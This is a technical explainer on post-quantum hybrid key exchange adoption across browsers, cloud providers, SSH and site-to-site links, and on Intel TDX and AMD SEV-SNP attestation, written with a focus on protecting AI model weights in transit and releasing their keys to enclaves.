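By then Kyber had changed slightly to become the final ML-KEM, and a client using one cannot agree on a key with a server using the other. The hybrid therefore needed a new group number. Google's *A new path for Kyber on the web* (2024) announced that Chrome 131 would drop the old number, 0x6399, and offer only 0x11EC (4588 in decimal). Chrome did not offer both because two post-quantum key shares would have made the ClientHello too large. Google suggested that servers support both for a while.

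A server that supported only the draft would still have accepted connections from newer browsers, but they would have used plain X25519, with no error message. F5, which makes network equipment, reported around mid-2025 that its BIG-IP product still supported only a draft version. Anyone who had turned on post-quantum protection on BIG-IP could have lost it without noticing.

Firefox made X25519MLKEM768 the default on desktop in version 132, in late 2024, and on Android in version 145, a year later. Support in server software came more slowly. OpenSSL, a library that many servers use for TLS, enabled the hybrid by default in version 3.5, in April 2025. Cloudflare's *PQC support* lists the hybrid as the default in the NGINX web server when compiled with that version, and in Java only from version 27. Apple enabled the hybrid across its operating systems in autumn 2025, with iOS 26 and macOS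 26.

Upgrading the software may not be enough to enable hybrid key exchange, because administrators have often listed the permitted groups by hand, and an old list can override the new default.

### Why a larger first message broke connections

A network packet usually carries at most about 1,500 bytes. The classical ClientHello almost always fit into one packet, but the 1,216-byte hybrid share pushes it into two. TLS has always allowed a ClientHello to span packets, but this happened so rarely that some software came to depend on receiving it in one.

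tldr.fail, a website about the problem, explains the usual fault in servers. A program collects incoming data with a function called read(), which returns whatever has arrived so far. A faulty server calls read() once, receives part of the ClientHello and rejects it as malformed. To fix this, the server has to look up the message's length, which is near the start of the message, and keep reading until it has that many bytes.

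The fault also affects servers with no post-quantum support, which close the connection instead of falling back to a classical group. The nginx mailing list's *Compatibility of X25519Kyber768 ClientHello* quotes Chrome's engineers, who traced one such failure to PayPal's Chinese site.

Versa Networks found that its firewall, which inspects TLS connections, dropped a connection if the two parts of the ClientHello arrived in the wrong order. Packets arrive out of order only occasionally, so the same site may load on one attempt and fail on the next. Versa released a fix in March 2025, almost a year after Chrome 124 came out.

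According to tldr.fail, the hosting company Vercel fixed its servers eight days after the problem was discovered in August 2023, and the security company Zscaler took six weeks. Palo Alto Networks took five months to fix a fault that appeared in October 2024. Google (2023) let company administrators turn off hybrid key exchange in Chrome while they waited for fixes.

Splitting the ClientHello caused fewer failures than the HelloRetryRequest, the message in which a server asks the client for a different key share. Ahmad (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for Post-Quantum Compatibility*, reported that about 0.34% of the servers Cloudflare scanned failed when its software sent a post-quantum key share. About 0.02% consistently failed on a split message. Another 0.32% mishandled the HelloRetryRequest by rejecting the second ClientHello, which the TLS standard requires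 them to accept.

Browsers largely avoid the retry problem because they also send a classical share. A program that sends only the hybrid share is more likely to encounter it. Since May 2026, the free test on Cloudflare's Radar site has reported both faults, so an administrator can check a server before relying on it (Cloudflare, 2026).

### What an extra round trip costs

To keep its first message small, a client can send only an X25519 share and accept an extra round trip if the server asks for the hybrid. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Implementation Considerations in TLS* (Schaumann, 2025) suggests this for programs that keep connections open for a long time and expect few servers to support the hybrid. If a client instead sends only a hybrid share, a server without ML-KEM can't extract the X25519 key from it, because using a key outside the exchange it was made for goes against cryptographic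 practice. The server has to ask for a separate X25519 share, which also adds a round trip.

The OpenSSL setting `X25519:X25519MLKEM768` is easy to misread because it lists both groups but makes the client send only the classical share. An asterisk before a group's name makes the client send that group's share.

If a client sends only an X25519 share, some servers that support the hybrid accept that share instead of asking for a retry. The connection then stays classical even though both ends support the hybrid, which is a more serious risk than delay. In *Automatic Key Exchange*, Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit found thousands of servers whose post-quantum support had never shown up in their traffic for this kind of reason.

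For years, Cloudflare opened its connections to customers' servers with an X25519 key share. Across the domains it scanned, about 52% of connections needed a retry. In September 2026 it announced that it would test each server daily and send the kind of share that server prefers. Retries fell to 3.7%, and the 90th-percentile setup time fell by more than 150 milliseconds.

That is a large saving for a web page that needs many short connections, but it hardly matters for model weights. Sending 400 gigabytes at 10 gigabits per second takes more than five minutes, so a retry adds well under 0.1% to the transfer time. The owner of the weights has little reason to accept a classical connection to save that time.

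### How much traffic uses the hybrid

In early 2024, nearly 2% of all TLS 1.3 connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum key exchange, according to *The state of the post-quantum Internet* (Westerbaan, 2024). The most widely quoted figure is the share of Cloudflare's requests from people, rather than bots, that use it. That share passed half in late October 2025 and 65% by about April 2026, according to heise online's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*. In August 2026, Ristic read about 71% from Cloudflare's dashboard.

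Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* notes that Cloudflare has enabled the hybrid on all the domains it serves. Its adoption figure therefore mostly shows how many visitors have a capable browser, which a few companies can change with an automatic update. When F5 examined browser traffic in 2025, 93% of Chrome requests came from versions that supported the hybrid, but Safari's lack of support held the overall share at 57%. Apple added support to Safari a few months later.

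Bots use the hybrid less than people do. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figure for all requests, including automated ones, as 57.3%, up from 32.0% a year earlier. Bots made 35.5% of requests that quarter, so if 71% of human requests used the hybrid, only about a third of bot requests did. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from slightly different periods, but it is more relevant to model weights than the headline number, since programs usually download the weights.

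Surveys of websites count each site once, however many visitors it has, and their results vary widely.

| What the figure covers | Share with the hybrid | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human requests to sites behind Cloudflare | About 71% | August 2026 | Cloudflare, read by Ristic |
| All requests to sites behind Cloudflare, including bots | 57.3% | July to September 2026 | Cloudflare, from TechnologyChecker |
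| 32,011 domains, mostly from a popularity ranking | 49.3% | 2026 | Dubey and Varshney (2026), in *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* |
| Top 100,000 domains | 39% | September 2025 | Schaumann, reported by Cloudflare |
| 843,584 reachable sites among the top million | 8.6% | Around mid-2025 | F5 |
| Customers' own servers behind Cloudflare | 12.8% | September 2026 | Ahmad and colleagues |

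F5's 8.6% is the oldest of these figures and probably too low even for its time. According to Ahmad's slides, Cloudflare relays traffic for about 20% of all websites, and it had already enabled the hybrid on nearly all of them, so a broad sample of sites should have shown a share of around 20% or more. Schaumann's scan of the top 100,000 domains found 28% in early 2025, while F5 found only 9.3% for a list of the same length. F5 used a different ranking and contacted each site's root domain, but it is unclear whether those choices explain such a large gap.

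The F5 results are still useful for comparing sites within one scan. More than 40% of the top 100 sites supported the hybrid, but only 4 of the 145 banks that F5 identified did. A quarter of the sites did not support TLS 1.3, which the hybrid requires.

Dubey and Varshney visited each domain with Chrome and recorded the key exchange it negotiated, so their 49.3% reflects what a Chrome user would have got in 2026. Their sample was much smaller than F5's and came mostly from a list of heavily visited sites, which adopt new methods sooner.

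The figure for customers' own servers, called origin servers, measures a different connection. When someone visits a site behind Cloudflare, the browser connects to Cloudflare, which may open a separate TLS connection to the origin server. Each connection negotiates its own keys, so a request can count towards the 71% even if the same data crosses the second connection under plain X25519. Ristic points out that a capable eavesdropper will attack the weaker part.

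Origin servers are slower to change because each owner or hosting company has to upgrade the software. Support rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 3.7% in October 2025 and 12.8% in September 2026. The rise followed the release of libraries that enable the hybrid by default, which suggests that most owners adopt it through routine updates rather than by choosing it.

### Why certificates are still classical

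Dubey and Varshney found no post-quantum certificates on the 32,011 domains they studied. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a site. Websites still use RSA or elliptic-curve signatures for their certificates.

Size is one reason. Google calculated that a typical TLS connection uses five signatures and two public keys to identify the server, including the signatures on its certificates and the handshake. ML-DSA keys and signatures are about 40 times the size of elliptic-curve ones. Using ML-DSA for all of them would add around 14 kilobytes to the handshake, more than ten times what the hybrid key exchange adds in each direction. Google cited a Cloudflare estimate that this would slow handshakes by 20 to 40%.

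Certificates also require more organisations to cooperate than key exchange does. A browser and a server can start using a new key exchange as soon as both support it. A new kind of certificate needs a certification authority with approved signing hardware and audited procedures, and browsers that trust the result. Most sites install one certificate for all visitors, so they can't change its algorithm until their oldest clients accept the new one. Installing two certificates solves that problem, but not every server supports it. Chrome doesn't plan to accept ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures on the public web. Its developers are working with Cloudflare on Merkle Tree Certificates, which need fewer signatures and keys in each handshake.

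This delay doesn't expose hybrid traffic recorded today, because the server's signature contributes nothing secret to the session keys. But an attacker who can forge the signatures could pose as a storage server in a live connection and receive an upload of weights, even if the connection uses X25519MLKEM768. If Valsorda's reading of the NSA's December advisory is right, that danger may already exist for certificates that use P-256.

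Organisations that control both ends of a connection can adopt post-quantum certificates sooner because they don't need public certification authorities or browser makers to agree. Cloudflare's customers can now use these certificates between Cloudflare and their own servers, according to Valenta and Guthrie's *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported*. Cloudflare plans to extend this to visitors' connections by mid-2027 and to complete its move to post-quantum authentication by 2029.

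## Are weights copied between clouds and data centres covered?

When a program copies model weights between machines, hybrid protection depends on the program's TLS library and the service at the other end, so browser adoption figures are weak evidence of whether these transfers have it.

Wiz's *State of Post Quantum Cryptography* (May 2026) reports hybrid key exchange on all of Google Cloud's API servers, on 13% of those at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and on none that it could find at Microsoft Azure. An API server receives programs' requests to a cloud service, for example to fetch a file or a key. Wiz is a cloud security company owned by Google, so it has an interest in a result that favours Google, but anyone can repeat the test by connecting to the same servers.

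The 13% makes AWS look worse than it is for model weights, because AWS upgraded the services that handle keys first. Clients were further behind, and only 10% of the requests Wiz saw to two of those services, the Key Management Service (KMS) and Secrets Manager, used a post-quantum key exchange. These requests are small but important, because when a program asks KMS to create or unwrap a data key, the reply normally contains the key itself, protected in transit only by TLS.

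### Which cloud services support the hybrid

AWS upgrades the servers it runs, which then use hybrid key exchange whenever a client offers it. Customers are responsible for upgrading their own programs, and those who run a load balancer, which spreads incoming connections over several machines, also have to pick a setting that allows the hybrid.

AWS announced post-quantum TLS key exchange for S3, its file storage service, in *Amazon S3 now supports post-quantum TLS key exchange on S3 endpoints* (2025), and added it to load balancers two days later (AWS, 2025). Google Cloud published a plan with dates for its post-quantum migration in August 2026. *Google Cloud Put Dates on Its PQC Migration* (Ivezic, 2026) compares that plan with what Google's rivals disclose.

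| Service | Hybrid available from | On by default? | What the customer has to do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | April 2025 | Yes | Upgrade the client | AWS |
| AWS Secrets Manager | April 2025 | Yes; AWS's own client tools also prefer it since April 2026 | Upgrade the client | AWS |
| Amazon S3 | November 2025 | Yes, except on Multi-Region Access Points | Upgrade the client | AWS |
| AWS load balancers | November 2025 | Depends on how the customer creates them | Choose a policy with "PQ" in its name; upgrade clients | AWS |
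| Google Cloud APIs, including Cloud Storage | Complete in 2026 | Yes | Upgrade the client; Google's own storage library is due in 2026 or 2027 | Ivezic |
| Google Cloud load balancers | 2026 | Planned from October 2026 | Turn it on in the TLS settings if it is off | Ivezic |
| Microsoft Azure APIs | Wiz found none in May 2026 | No | Encrypt the weights before uploading them | Wiz |

Load balancers are the easiest place to make a mistake. According to AWS's *Security policies for your Application Load Balancer*, a balancer created in the web console gets a security policy that includes hybrid key exchange. One created from the command line, or with the automation tools CloudFormation and CDK, gets a policy from 2016 unless the engineer names another. The 2016 policy doesn't support TLS 1.3, so no client can negotiate the hybrid. Companies that run many servers tend to automate this work,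 so they are more likely to get the old policy. AWS's *Migrating to quantum-resistant cryptography* advises them to name a policy and to block the creation of balancers that use unapproved policies.

A load balancer also opens a second connection, to the machines behind it. On AWS, the policy for incoming connections determines the policy for this second one, and the customer can't set it separately. According to Google Cloud's *Post-quantum TLS*, the hybrid key exchange covers only the connection between client and balancer. Google planned to make the hybrid the default for that connection after October 2026 and, a year later, to remove the option to defer it.

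Azure has the largest gap of the three. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline* reports that Microsoft now aims to move its critical products and services to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, which Ivezic notes is four years earlier than it had planned. Microsoft has added hybrid key exchange to the TLS library in Windows, according to *New Windows 11 Features to Secure Today's Data in a Post-Quantum World*. A Windows machine can therefore offer hybrid key exchange, but its connection to Azure stays classical until the Azure server accepts the offer. If the owner encrypts the weights before uploading them, they are safe on that connection as long as the data key travels by a route that uses hybrid key exchange.

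Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, has served model files through CloudFront, AWS's network of servers placed close to users. CloudFront uses hybrid key exchange with any client that offers it, and the site's owner doesn't have to do anything. AWS's status table lists hybrid support as "coming soon" for CloudFront's own connection to the server that stores the original file, so a download could use hybrid key exchange between CloudFront and the user but classical key exchange before that. This matters for the private models that companies keep on Hugging Face, but not for openly published weights, which aren't secret.

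### Why a classical connection goes unnoticed

TLS falls back the same way when the client lacks the hybrid. The transfer succeeds over plain X25519 or P-256, and neither side reports an error.

The cause is usually an old TLS library. Fewer than 15% of the OpenSSL installations that Wiz saw were recent enough to support post-quantum key exchange, which requires version 3.5 or later. About 4% of companies had at least one installation whose settings prevented post-quantum key exchange. The Go programming language includes its own TLS code, and 60% of Go installations were recent enough.

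AWS's *Enabling hybrid post-quantum TLS* gives the minimum version for each of its client libraries.

| AWS client | What it needs to use the hybrid |
|---|---|
| Command-line tool on Linux | Version 2.34.54, which includes its own copy of OpenSSL |
| Python (boto3) on Linux | OpenSSL 3.5 and a system policy that permits post-quantum groups |
| Go | Go 1.24 |
| Node.js | Version 22.20 or 24.9 |
| Rust | A release after 29 August 2025 |
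| Java 2.x | Version 2.35.11 with AWS's own HTTP client |
| Swift, PowerShell | AWS has no plans to add support |

Python matters most here, because AI developers write much of their tooling in it. On Linux, the operating system keeps a separate policy that lists which cryptographic methods programs may use by default, so upgrading OpenSSL isn't enough. On Amazon Linux 2023, an administrator has to switch that policy to one that includes the post-quantum groups. Without that change, a fully patched machine can still fetch keys and weights over classical connections.

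A client can also lose post-quantum protection if it isn't updated. AWS planned to remove draft Kyber from its servers in 2026, after which clients that don't support a newer post-quantum method would fall back to a classical key exchange.

### How to detect a classical connection

AWS records requests to its services in a log called CloudTrail. For services that support it, the `keyExchange` field in each entry's `tlsDetails` section names the key exchange method the connection used. The connection was hybrid if the value is `X25519MLKEM768` or `SecP256r1MLKEM768`, and classical if it is `x25519`, `secp256r1` or `secp384r1`. AWS's *Protecting your secrets from tomorrow's quantum risks* explains that a classical value for Secrets Manager means the client did not offer ML-KEM, so the next step is to check the client's version and settings.

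Finding the transfer of the weights takes more work than finding the key request. CloudTrail treats uploads and downloads of individual files as "data events", which SecurityWeek quotes AWS as saying it does not log by default and charges extra for. AWS's *Using hybrid post-quantum TLS with Amazon S3* notes that S3's server access log records the TLS version and cipher suite but not the key exchange. This log can't show whether a TLS 1.3 connection was hybrid or classical, because the cipher suite has the same name in both cases.

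AWS provides a filter for KMS that searches the log for calls where the key exchange is missing or doesn't include ML-KEM, and raises an alarm at the first one. The filter skips calls that another AWS service makes on the customer's behalf, because their log entries have no `tlsDetails` section. For example, when S3 decrypts a file, S3 makes the call to KMS, and the customer can't see from the log which key exchange protected that call.

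An alarm comes too late to protect the data key in that call. The log doesn't contain the key either, so the operator has to use the caller, the time and the identity of the wrapping key to work out which data key the call exposed. Encrypting the weights again under a new data key and deleting every old copy helps only if no eavesdropper has already copied the old ciphertext.

Wiz found that Google Cloud and Azure did not log the key exchange at all. Operators there have to look at the client's side of the connection, for instance with the network analysis program Wireshark. To check whether a server supports the hybrid, they can run this command with the server's name in place of HOST:

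`openssl s_client -groups X25519MLKEM768 -connect HOST:443`

OpenSSL then offers only the hybrid, and the handshake fails if the server doesn't support it. The same command works for the hosts that a Hugging Face download link points to. It tests only the server, though, and the program that copies the weights may use a different TLS library and still connect with a classical key exchange.

### How to refuse one

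Cloud customers have few ways to make a server refuse classical connections. S3 customers can require a minimum TLS version, according to AWS's *Protecting data in transit with encryption*. Requiring TLS 1.3 excludes clients that could never use the hybrid, but the server still accepts TLS 1.3 clients that offer only X25519. AWS's post-quantum policies for load balancers also accept classical clients, and customers can't write their own policies for Application Load Balancers. Porter and Peters (2025), in *PQC in plaintext*, promised that Google Cloud administrators would be able to monitor the use of post-quantum protection and enforce it across their organisation.

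The client is the more reliable place to refuse classical key exchange. If it offers only hybrid groups, the connection to a server without them fails. Both OpenSSL and Go let a programmer restrict the list of groups. The restriction should apply only to the program that moves weights and keys, because applying it to the whole machine would also cut off every service that lacks the hybrid, including Azure's if its servers haven't changed since Wiz's scan. A failed transfer is better than a classical one, because an engineer will notice and fix the failure, but nobody can take back a recording.

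An owner who runs both ends, such as two of its own data centres, can configure the receiving server in the same way. The owner has little reason to leave the classical groups on, since it has no unknown clients to support.

### What the larger handshake costs

The two hybrid key shares add up to 2,336 bytes, against 64 bytes for plain X25519, so each handshake grows by 2,272 bytes. Suppose an owner sends one terabyte of weights, spread over many files, in parts of 8 MB, and opens a new connection for every part. The transfer then needs

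1,000,000 MB ÷ 8 MB = 125,000 handshakes

125,000 × 2,272 bytes = 284 MB of extra data

That is 0.03% of the terabyte. At 10 gigabits per second, it takes about a quarter of a second to send.

In a test published in April 2025, AWS measured how fast a single thread on one of its servers could request new data keys, one after another, from KMS in the same region. It took 500 one-second measurements for each setting, using X25519MLKEM768 in the hybrid runs and P-256 in the classical ones. When the program kept its connection open between requests, which is the default in the Java library AWS used, the rate was 216.1 requests per second with classical key exchange and 216.0 with hybrid, or 0.05% lower. That difference could easily be chance, because the middle 80% of measurements ranged from about 194 to 240 requests per second.

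The terabyte example opens a new connection for each part, so AWS's other result is the closer match. With a new handshake for each request, the rate fell from 108.7 to 106.2 requests per second, a loss of 2.3%. Each request took roughly 0.2 milliseconds longer. If the owner sent the 125,000 parts one after another, the hybrid would add about 27 seconds to a transfer that takes more than 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

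Opening the connections would add far more time than the hybrid does. In the same test, a request on a new classical connection took about 4.6 milliseconds longer than one on an open connection, which adds up to nine and a half minutes over 125,000 parts. An owner who wants a faster transfer can reuse connections, which nearly eliminates both delays, and would gain nothing worthwhile by dropping the hybrid. Real transfer programs also send many parts in parallel, so the delays overlap.

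AWS's post on the test gives the extra data as about 1,600 bytes per handshake, which is less than the key shares alone add. Another AWS post gives 2.3 kilobytes, close to the 2,272 bytes here. Either figure would lead to the same conclusion.

### SSH and the providers' own networks

Engineers often copy files between their own machines with scp or rsync over SSH, a protocol that has its own key exchange. OpenSSH, the most common implementation, has used a hybrid of ML-KEM-768 and X25519 by default since version 10.0, released in April 2025. Wiz found that only 4.4% of installations were that recent. Many of the others may still be protected, because version 9.0 introduced a different hybrid in 2022, using a post-quantum algorithm that NIST has not standardised.

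After weights reach a cloud provider, copies may also move between its buildings over its own network. Google encrypts traffic between its services with a protocol called ALTS. Its roadmap lists protection of ALTS against later decryption as complete in 2025. Porter and Peters wrote that Google had moved key exchange for its internal traffic to ML-KEM, and that customers' workloads benefit without customers having to do anything.

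AWS has published less about its internal links. Its status table covers the servers customers connect to and the resources they configure. According to its migration page, it is concentrating on data in transit, particularly customer connections over the internet.

Ivezic points out that nobody outside a provider can audit its internal systems, so customers have to rely on its statements about these links. Owners who encrypt the weights before uploading them and don't give the provider the data key depend much less on those statements.

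### Links between sites

Companies often connect their data centres to each other or to a cloud with IPsec, which encrypts packets between two gateways. The gateways normally agree on keys through a separate protocol, IKEv2, using an elliptic-curve or older finite-field Diffie-Hellman exchange. AWS's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes work at the IETF, in which AWS takes part, to add ML-KEM to IKEv2.

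Cloudflare took a different route for the network appliance it supplies to companies. The appliance opens a hybrid TLS 1.3 connection to Cloudflare's network, shares a symmetric secret over it, and feeds that secret into the IPsec layer that encrypts the packets (Cloudflare, 2026). An eavesdropper who recorded the tunnel would have to break the hybrid key exchange to read it. In February 2026, the appliance was generally available, but post-quantum support in Cloudflare's broader IPsec service was still in closed beta. Google's roadmap lists post-quantum support in its own VPN service for 2026 or 2027.

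If the weights travel over a hybrid TLS connection inside an IPsec tunnel, they stay protected even if the tunnel's key exchange is classical, because an eavesdropper still has to break the TLS layer. The tunnel's key exchange matters when the traffic inside has no encryption of its own, as with many shared network drives.

On a private fibre between two buildings, operators can use MACsec, which encrypts Ethernet traffic between two directly connected devices with AES. Operators often enter the same secret key into both devices by hand. MACsec then derives its session keys without any public-key cryptography, so an attacker who recorded the traffic could use a quantum computer only against AES. The original key still has to reach the devices safely. If an engineer sent it over a classical SSH connection, an eavesdropper with a quantum computer could recover it from a recording of that connection.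 Some devices instead get their key by logging in to an authentication server, and that key usually depends on a TLS handshake. Google lists Cloud Interconnect, its private line into the cloud, for 2026 or 2027.

WireGuard, a VPN protocol built into Linux, uses X25519 and can't negotiate anything else, so an operator can't turn on a hybrid group as in TLS. But each pair of machines can mix an extra 256-bit shared key into the handshake, which keeps recorded traffic safe even if someone breaks X25519. As with MACsec, this works only if the extra key never travelled over a connection that an eavesdropper could later decrypt.

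### Inside the cluster

Large models run on many machines at once. One machine may read the weights from storage and broadcast them to the others over high-speed Ethernet or InfiniBand, a fast network designed for computing clusters. InfiniBand has traditionally sent data unencrypted. It separates users with partition keys, which are access-control labels in each packet, not encryption keys. Ordinary Ethernet doesn't encrypt data either.

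On a network like this, someone who taps a cable can read the weights immediately, without a quantum computer, and there is no key exchange to upgrade. Some network adapters can run IPsec or MACsec in hardware, and the operator then has to consider how the two ends agree on their keys, just as between sites. Cloud customers can rarely check which of these protections, if any, a provider has turned on in a particular cluster. A model owner who doesn't trust the operator has to make sure the weights are encrypted before they leave each enclave.

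## How does an enclave prove itself and receive the key to the weights?

The key service sends the data key only after checking an attestation. The host carries every message between the service and the enclave, so the attestation must tie together the approved software, the processor it runs on and the enclave's public key in a way the host can't alter.

*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes an encrypted boot in which the virtual machine's disk has an encrypted partition, which could hold the weights, and a small unencrypted part containing an attestation agent. The agent starts during boot, sends an attestation in response to a nonce from the owner's server, and mounts the encrypted partition once the server has released the key. The host can read and change the agent, so the owner relies on the attestation to reveal any change.

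### How the hardware measures the software

Under Intel TDX, the host's hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) still creates the enclave, but it has to go through the TDX module, software signed by Intel that the processor runs in a mode closed to the hypervisor. When the hypervisor adds a page of memory, the module hashes the page's address and then its contents, in blocks of 256 bytes. The hashes accumulate in a 48-byte value called MRTD, which changes if the hypervisor adds a different page or leaves one out.

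MRTD covers only the initial memory, which holds the virtual machine's firmware. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, cover what loads afterwards. They start at zero, and software inside the enclave can change them only by extending them:

new RTMR = SHA-384(old RTMR ‖ value)

The firmware extends one of the runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) with a hash of the operating system's kernel before starting the kernel. A malicious kernel could extend the register again, but it couldn't restore the value the approved kernel would have left without finding an input that makes SHA-384 produce a chosen output. By convention, RTMR0 covers the firmware's configuration, RTMR1 the kernel and its boot parameters, and RTMR2 the operating system's applications. Intel (2023) leaves RTMR3 to whoever runs the workload.

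On AMD machines, the Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, takes the measurement. According to *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022), its firmware hashes each initial page and the page's metadata into a running value called the launch digest. The digest is final when the launch ends, and the attestation report has no registers to record later software, so the owner has to extend the measurement from inside, for example with initial software that checks the kernel's hash before starting it. Powell also suggests a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records what a computer loads.

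AMD also lets the owner sign an "identity block" containing the expected launch digest and a security policy. The firmware refuses to start the virtual machine if the digest, the policy or the signature is wrong, and it puts a hash of the owner's public key in every report. A key service can then check for that hash instead of keeping a list of approved digests.

### How an Intel machine signs its quote

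The agent asks the TDX module for a TD report and supplies 64 bytes of report data of the enclave's choosing. The TD report contains the measurements, the versions of the platform's security components, and a message authentication code, a checksum computed with a secret key. That key never leaves the processor, so a remote server can't check the authentication code.

A program called the Quoting Enclave signs the TD report so that others can check it. The program runs on the same machine but outside the virtual machine, in SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, which isolates a single program. It has the processor verify the report's authentication code, then signs the report with an attestation key on the elliptic curve P-256 to produce a quote. The host carries the messages and could block them, but any change it made to the quote would invalidate the signature.

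A verifier also needs a reason to trust the attestation key. Intel describes how a machine sets up the chain:

1. The Quoting Enclave generates the attestation key pair and keeps the private key to itself.
2. It sends the public key to another Intel program in SGX, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which confirms that the two are on the same machine.
3. The Provisioning Certification Enclave signs a statement containing a hash of the attestation public key. It uses the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which the processor derives for that platform and its current firmware versions.
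4. Intel issues a certificate for the public half of the PCK, which chains up to Intel's root certificate.

The quote includes the attestation public key and the PCK certificate, so a verifier can follow the signatures from Intel's root down to the measurements. Because the PCK depends on the firmware versions, a machine with old firmware can't sign under a certificate issued for newer firmware.

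In June 2026, Linux developers were reviewing patches titled *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension*, which would let the TDX module generate quotes without a separate Quoting Enclave.

### How Intel issues and distributes the certificates

Intel can certify a machine's PCK only after the operator registers the machine. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that the machine's startup firmware prepares a file called the platform manifest, which describes the processors and contains secret keys they share. The firmware encrypts those keys with the public key of Intel's registration service. The operator then sends the manifest to Intel, which uses the shared keys to generate the PCK certificate. The operator repeats this after adding or replacing a processor and after some security updates.

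Cheng and colleagues explain that, on multiprocessor machines, the PCK derives from these shared keys. Someone who recovered the shared keys from a manifest could probably certify a false attestation key and sign false quotes in that machine's name. Most public-key operations in attestation are signatures, but here public-key encryption protects a long-lived secret.

Intel distributes PCK certificates, revocation lists and the expected firmware versions through its Provisioning Certification Service. Its terms don't allow production systems to query the service each time they check a quote, so operators have to run a cache. The data for checking quotes currently expires after 30 days. A verifier that refreshes its copy only at expiry could therefore accept a machine for almost a month after Intel revoked its certificate.

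### What the verifier has to check

Intel provides a library that checks a quote's signatures up to Intel's root, the revocation lists, the identity of the Quoting Enclave and the firmware versions. It does not check what the virtual machine is running. Anyone can rent a TDX machine, run their own program on it and get a valid quote, so a key service that relied only on these checks would release the weights key to anyone with a TDX machine.

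The owner's policy must also require the service to compare MRTD and the RTMRs with the values for the approved software, compare the report data with the value it expects, and confirm that the debug flags are all zero. Intel advises against giving production secrets to a virtual machine with any debug flag set.

Outdated firmware is harder to judge. After Intel publishes a security fix, machines that haven't received it get an "out of date" result. A verifier may still accept them for a grace period that it chooses. If the owner of the weights refuses them all, some rented GPUs will be unusable until the cloud provider patches the machines, but if the owner accepts them, the key may go to a machine with a publicly known flaw.

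### How an AMD machine signs its report

AMD's process doesn't need a separate signing program on the host. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the Secure Processor's firmware can place secret keys in the virtual machine's encrypted memory at launch. The enclave encrypts its request for a report with one of these keys, so the hypervisor can pass the request on but can't read it. The request includes 64 bytes of report data, as with TDX.

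The firmware returns an attestation report with 672 bytes of content, followed by a 512-byte signature field. The content includes the launch digest, the policy, the firmware versions, a chip identifier and the report data. The firmware signs this content with ECDSA on the P-384 curve, the only signature algorithm in the specification.

The signing key is normally the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK. The firmware derives it from a secret unique to the chip and from the version numbers of the Secure Processor's software and the main processor's microcode. A security update therefore changes the key. The firmware can compute the VCEK for its own version or an older one, but not for a newer one, so a valid signature shows that the machine runs at least the version on the certificate.

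The hypervisor can have the firmware sign with the key for an older version, which keeps reports valid while customers fetch certificates for the new version. Powell therefore advises owners to also check the committed version, the oldest version the machine can still go back to. The hypervisor can also turn off signing with the chip's key. The signature field then contains only zeros, and a key service must reject the report.

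The verifier gets the VCEK's certificate from AMD's Key Distribution System, a public web service. It sends the processor family, the chip's identifier and the firmware versions, and AMD generates the certificate on request. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), an intermediate key signs the VCEK's certificate, and a root key signs the intermediate key's certificate. Both are 4,096-bit RSA keys with certificates that last 25 years. A VCEK certificate lasts seven years; the example on the IETF's wiki, for instance, runs from April 2025 to April 2032. An attacker who broke any one of the three keys could forge a report.

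According to AMD's specification, the service uses TLS 1.2, which can't use the hybrid key exchange. This doesn't expose the weights, because the certificates are public and the verifier checks their signatures.

Operators can also fetch certificates for firmware that AMD hasn't released yet, so that updates don't interrupt attestation. To issue these certificates, AMD must be able to compute the keys of its customers' chips. Intel seems to be in a similar position, because it decrypts the shared keys from the manifests. A model owner who relies on either system trusts the chip maker not to sign false attestations and to keep these secrets safe.

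### The key for cloud providers

Cloud providers can use a different signing key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD keeps secret seeds for each enrolled provider and derives the VLEK from a seed and the firmware version. The provider requests the key material for a particular chip, and AMD encrypts it so that only that chip can load it. The VLEK is also a P-384 key, and the firmware can use it wherever it would use the VCEK. A provider can prevent its customers' virtual machines from using the VCEK.

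A VLEK certificate is easier for a verifier to manage than a VCEK certificate because it belongs to a provider and a firmware version rather than to one chip. But an attacker who stole or broke a VLEK could sign reports in the name of the provider's whole fleet at that firmware version. An attacker who broke a VCEK could sign only for one chip, which an owner can block if the policy lists the permitted machines.

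### How report data binds a key to the enclave

If the report data contained only the nonce and the enclave sent its public key separately, the host could pass on the genuine attestation but replace the public key with its own. The key service would find the signature, measurements and nonce correct, and would encrypt the data key to the host's public key.

To prevent this, the enclave generates a key pair in its protected memory and puts both values into the report data before requesting the attestation:

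report data = hash(nonce ‖ public key)

The key service calculates the same hash from the nonce it sent and the public key it received. If the host has swapped the key, the result won't match the hash in the report data. The host can't change the report data to match, because the hardware's signature covers it. It also can't get the approved software to submit another key. It could start a virtual machine that submits one, but that machine would have different measurements. AMD lets the host request a report about a running enclave directly, but the firmware then fills the report data with zeros.

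The binding also defeats relay attacks, in which a compromised machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine enclave and returns its answer. The verifier gets a valid attestation, but the attacker can't decrypt the verifier's reply because only the genuine enclave has the private key.

The report data field is 64 bytes, the length of a SHA-512 hash, so it can hold the hash of a public key of any size. Intel also lists putting the public key itself in the field. A 32-byte X25519 key fits, but an RSA key is several times too long.

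The enclave can use the bound key to sign a TLS handshake instead of using it for encryption. In a design described by Cheng and colleagues, the enclave acts as a TLS server and puts the attestation inside its own certificate, and whoever connects checks both. If a key service connected this way, the TLS key exchange, which can be X25519MLKEM768, would protect the data key.

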